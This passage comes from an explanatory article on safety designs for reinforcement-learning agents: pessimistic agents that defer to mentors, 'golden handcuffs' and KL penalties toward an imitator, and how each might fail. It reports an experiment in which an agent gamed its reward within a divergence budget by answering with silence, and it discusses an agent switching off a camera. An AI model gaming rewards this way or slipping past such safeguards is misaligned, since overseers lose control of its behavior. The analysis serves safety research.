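The threshold has to be extremely high. Suppose the truth starts with a weight of one in a thousand and the twin starts with a thousandth of that, one in a million. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could act alone for a while first, which would raise the truth's weight. If it rose to ½, the twin's weight would rise to one in 2,000.

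| Threshold β | Bound if the twin has one in a million | Bound if the twin has one in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 0.9999 | no guarantee | 20% |
| 0.999995 | no guarantee | 1% |
| 0.99999999 | 1% | 0.002% |

The guarantee covers only the step at which E happens. In an example of Cohen and Hutter's, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives ½, so the agent learns to favor heads, whatever β is. An observer will eventually become 99% sure that the choices don't come from a fair coin, and would be unlikely to become that sure if the mentor made every choice. With β close to 1, the theorem implies that the mentor probably makes the choice that convinces the observer. An agent might similarly create a situation in which an ordinary action by the mentor triggers a disaster.

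### Losing one model

Suppose an agent can continue its usual work or try a new plan, and has three models left.

| Model | Weight | Value of the usual work | Value of the new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 27% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 3% | 0.6 | 0 |

AIXI would average the models, value the plan at about 0.85 and go ahead. With β = 0.98, the pessimistic agent has to keep all three models, so the plan's worst case is 0 and the agent continues its usual work. With β = 0.95, it needs to keep only A and B, so the plan's worst case rises to 0.8 and the agent goes ahead.

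A small error in the weights does the same damage as a lower threshold. If an approximate calculation gives C a weight of 1.5% instead of 3%, A and B together have 98.5%, and C is excluded even at β = 0.98. AIXI's valuation of the plan would barely change, because it is a weighted average and C has little weight, but the cautious agent's valuation is a minimum, which C alone can determine.

Engineers often represent uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks. Even if each network were drawn at random from the correct beliefs, an ensemble of ten would miss model C 74% of the time. To have a 95% chance of including a twin with a weight of one in a million, an ensemble would need about three million networks.

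Context trees fail for another reason. Suppose actions and rewards are single bits, and action 0 has brought a reward in four of ten tries. A tree that ignores the action predicts a reward with probability 0.41 for either action. A tree that uses the action predicts 0.41 for action 0 and ½ for action 1, which the agent has never tried. The worst-case probability is 0.41 for both actions, so a pessimistic agent has no reason to avoid action 1, even if it is fatal. This happens because each tree averages over everything that might happen at an unused leaf, including disasters. To restore caution, a designer would have to treat each possible leaf probability as a separate model.

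A sampling search can miss rare disasters. It can also make the agent defer too often, because the lowest of many noisy estimates tends to be too low, which makes familiar work look dangerous.

AIXItl's rule about claims would suit this design better. It could be adapted so that a program may claim no more than its policy's value in the worst plausible model. While the twin is in the plausible set, a program about to cause E could then validly claim only zero, however little time it had. If the agent calls the mentor when every claim is zero or a program runs out of time, tight limits would mostly make it defer more. This is an inference, and it is unclear whether anyone could find useful proofs about the plausible set.

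### Golden handcuffs

A newer design, in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), has no cut-off for excluding models. The agent's hypotheses include rewards as low as −L, a large negative number, although the true rewards always lie between 0 and 1. The agent maximizes ordinary expected reward over its whole mixture. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. If its best expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor chooses the action.

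If C predicts −1,000 instead of 0 in the three-model example, the plan's average value is about −29, and halving C's weight only raises it to about −14. Errors in the weights now change the value gradually. A model can still be too unlikely to matter. In this example, the plan becomes attractive once C's weight falls below about one in 3,700, and a larger L lowers that threshold.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that simple unprecedented events happen first while a mentor is in control, not under the reward-maximizing policy. They also give a rate at which their agent learns to do as well as the best of several mentors. No such rate was given for the 2020 agent. The handover to the agent can still be slow. In the theorem, a mentor takes over at step t with probability t<sup>−1/3</sup>, for a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of t. With a discount factor of 0.99, mentors would be in control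 about 70% of the time around step one million and about 4% around step 10<sup>12</sup>.

This design might suit a context-tree agent well. Suppose one bit of each percept signals a reward of −1,000. In 300 steps of action 0, the bit has never been 1, and the usual reward is 0.9. The estimator gives the signal a 1 in 602 chance on another step of action 0. The expected reward is then about −0.8, so the agent can act for itself. For the untried action 1, the tree that conditions on the action gives the signal a chance of ½. Averaging this with the prediction of the tree that ignores the action gives about 25%, and the expected reward is about −250, which even a short search would detect.

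CTW gives every outcome some probability, which let the earlier agent try unknown actions freely. We can infer that the same property would make this agent cautious. But CTW detects novelty only in recent bits, so it would not treat a dangerous plan made up of familiar moves as new.

### Staying close to an imitator

Developers of language models commonly use a related safeguard. They train the model on reward, but penalize it for moving too far from a base model that has learned to imitate human text. They usually measure this distance by the KL divergence, which is the average strength of the evidence that the trained model's output came from it and not from the base model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) compared a theorem about this safeguard with the behavior of a trained model in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*.

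The theorem assumes that the base model is an ideal Bayesian imitator of trusted people. Suppose an event E has just happened for the first time. Then for any target v below the best achievable value, some policy exceeds v while its divergence from the imitator, over its whole remaining life, is at most roughly

$$K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)+\text{a constant}$$

bits. Here K is the length of the shortest program for something, U is the agent's utility function and ξ(h) is the probability that the imitator's mixture gave to the history.

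The proof again pairs every model of how the people behave with a twin, which makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts reward-seeking actions. The twin's program is only slightly longer, and data from before E cannot count against it. The imitator must therefore give the twin non-negligible probability once E happens, even if the people would never act that way. An agent incurs a penalty for switching to the twin's behavior, but continuing that behavior adds nothing to it. If the extra program takes 30 bits, the total penalty is 30 bits whether the agent continues for ten steps or ten thousand.

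More training data hardly helps, because as the data grows, the complexity of the simplest event that has never happened increases more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

For the experiment, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, as the base model. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's, and the agent earned more reward when the student's replies were more positive. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The agent had a fixed divergence limit of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation (a nat is about 1.4 bits).

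With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences, and later ones used very little. It also dropped the blank lines between turns to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it moved toward the same behavior with moderate success. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agents gave empty responses about as often, and the 20-nat agents gave them more often.

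A second language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared the teachers. It chose the base model over the 20-nat agents in 88.7% of pairs and over the 10-nat agents in 84.7%. It chose the 10-nat agents over the 20-nat agents in 82.3% of pairs.

A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If so, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the imitator while moving further than that from the people the imitator had learned from, which the theorem shows can happen. The divergence also arose all at once at the start, which fits the proof well. The experiment didn't test the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple, since silence is simple for other reasons. It also had only seven training runs, and the team discarded one because the agent had learned too little.

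This result, unlike a guarantee, could become more relevant as approximations improve, because a weak imitator may wrongly rule out strange behavior, while a careful one keeps it possible in new situations. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose a pessimistic imitator, which assigns each action the lowest probability given by any of its plausible models and asks for help with the probability left over. If the plausible models include the true model of the people being imitated, the imitator never makes an action more likely than those people would, so an agent that stays close to the imitator stays at least as close to the people.

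Suppose a model with 97% of the weight predicts that people would never switch off a camera in some new situation, and another with 3% predicts that they certainly would. A Bayesian imitator gives the act a probability of 3%, so an agent could choose it if allowed to diverge from the imitator by about 3.5 nats. The pessimistic imitator gives the act a probability of zero, so no finite limit on divergence would allow it. This protection again depends on keeping the right model in the set.

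Nobody knew how to approximate the pessimistic imitator with a practical amount of computation, so the team could not test it. They suggest that an ensemble may be a step toward such an approximation, but are reluctant to recommend an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the important possibilities.

### Porting the designs to language models

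AIXI Labs hopes to close this gap. Its plan draws heavily on Cohen's guarantees and includes both further theory and practical versions, which it expects to require somewhat new machine learning methods. It thinks success is plausible only if superintelligence arrives a little later than some expect and alignment turns out to be fairly easy. Its first projects, in 2026, were on agent foundations and the theory of reinforcement learning, with more experiments due to follow.

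One commenter suggested a quicker test using a version of MC-AIXI in which a language model proposes the actions and writes programs that define the reward. This version would not be superintelligent, but it might be enough to study the safety properties. AIXI Labs replied that it does not plan to build approximations of AIXI and would, if anything, argue against training language models to be more like AIXI.

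The published evidence for these designs is still almost entirely mathematical. The Mixtral experiment showed a weakness in the usual safeguard but did not show that a replacement works, and Ebtekar and Cohen's paper contains theorems but no experiments.

The definitions suggest where these guarantees would be hard to transfer to language models. Training in short episodes resembles BoMAI's design, but a language model that browses the web or edits live software affects the outside world before its episode ends, so the sealed-room argument does not apply. The golden handcuffs theorem needs a learner that becomes less confident of avoiding a terrible reward when something new happens, and ordinary training does not guarantee this. A model can easily be told that such a reward is possible, but a network that has never received one may still predict that it never will, even in situations unlike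 any in its training.
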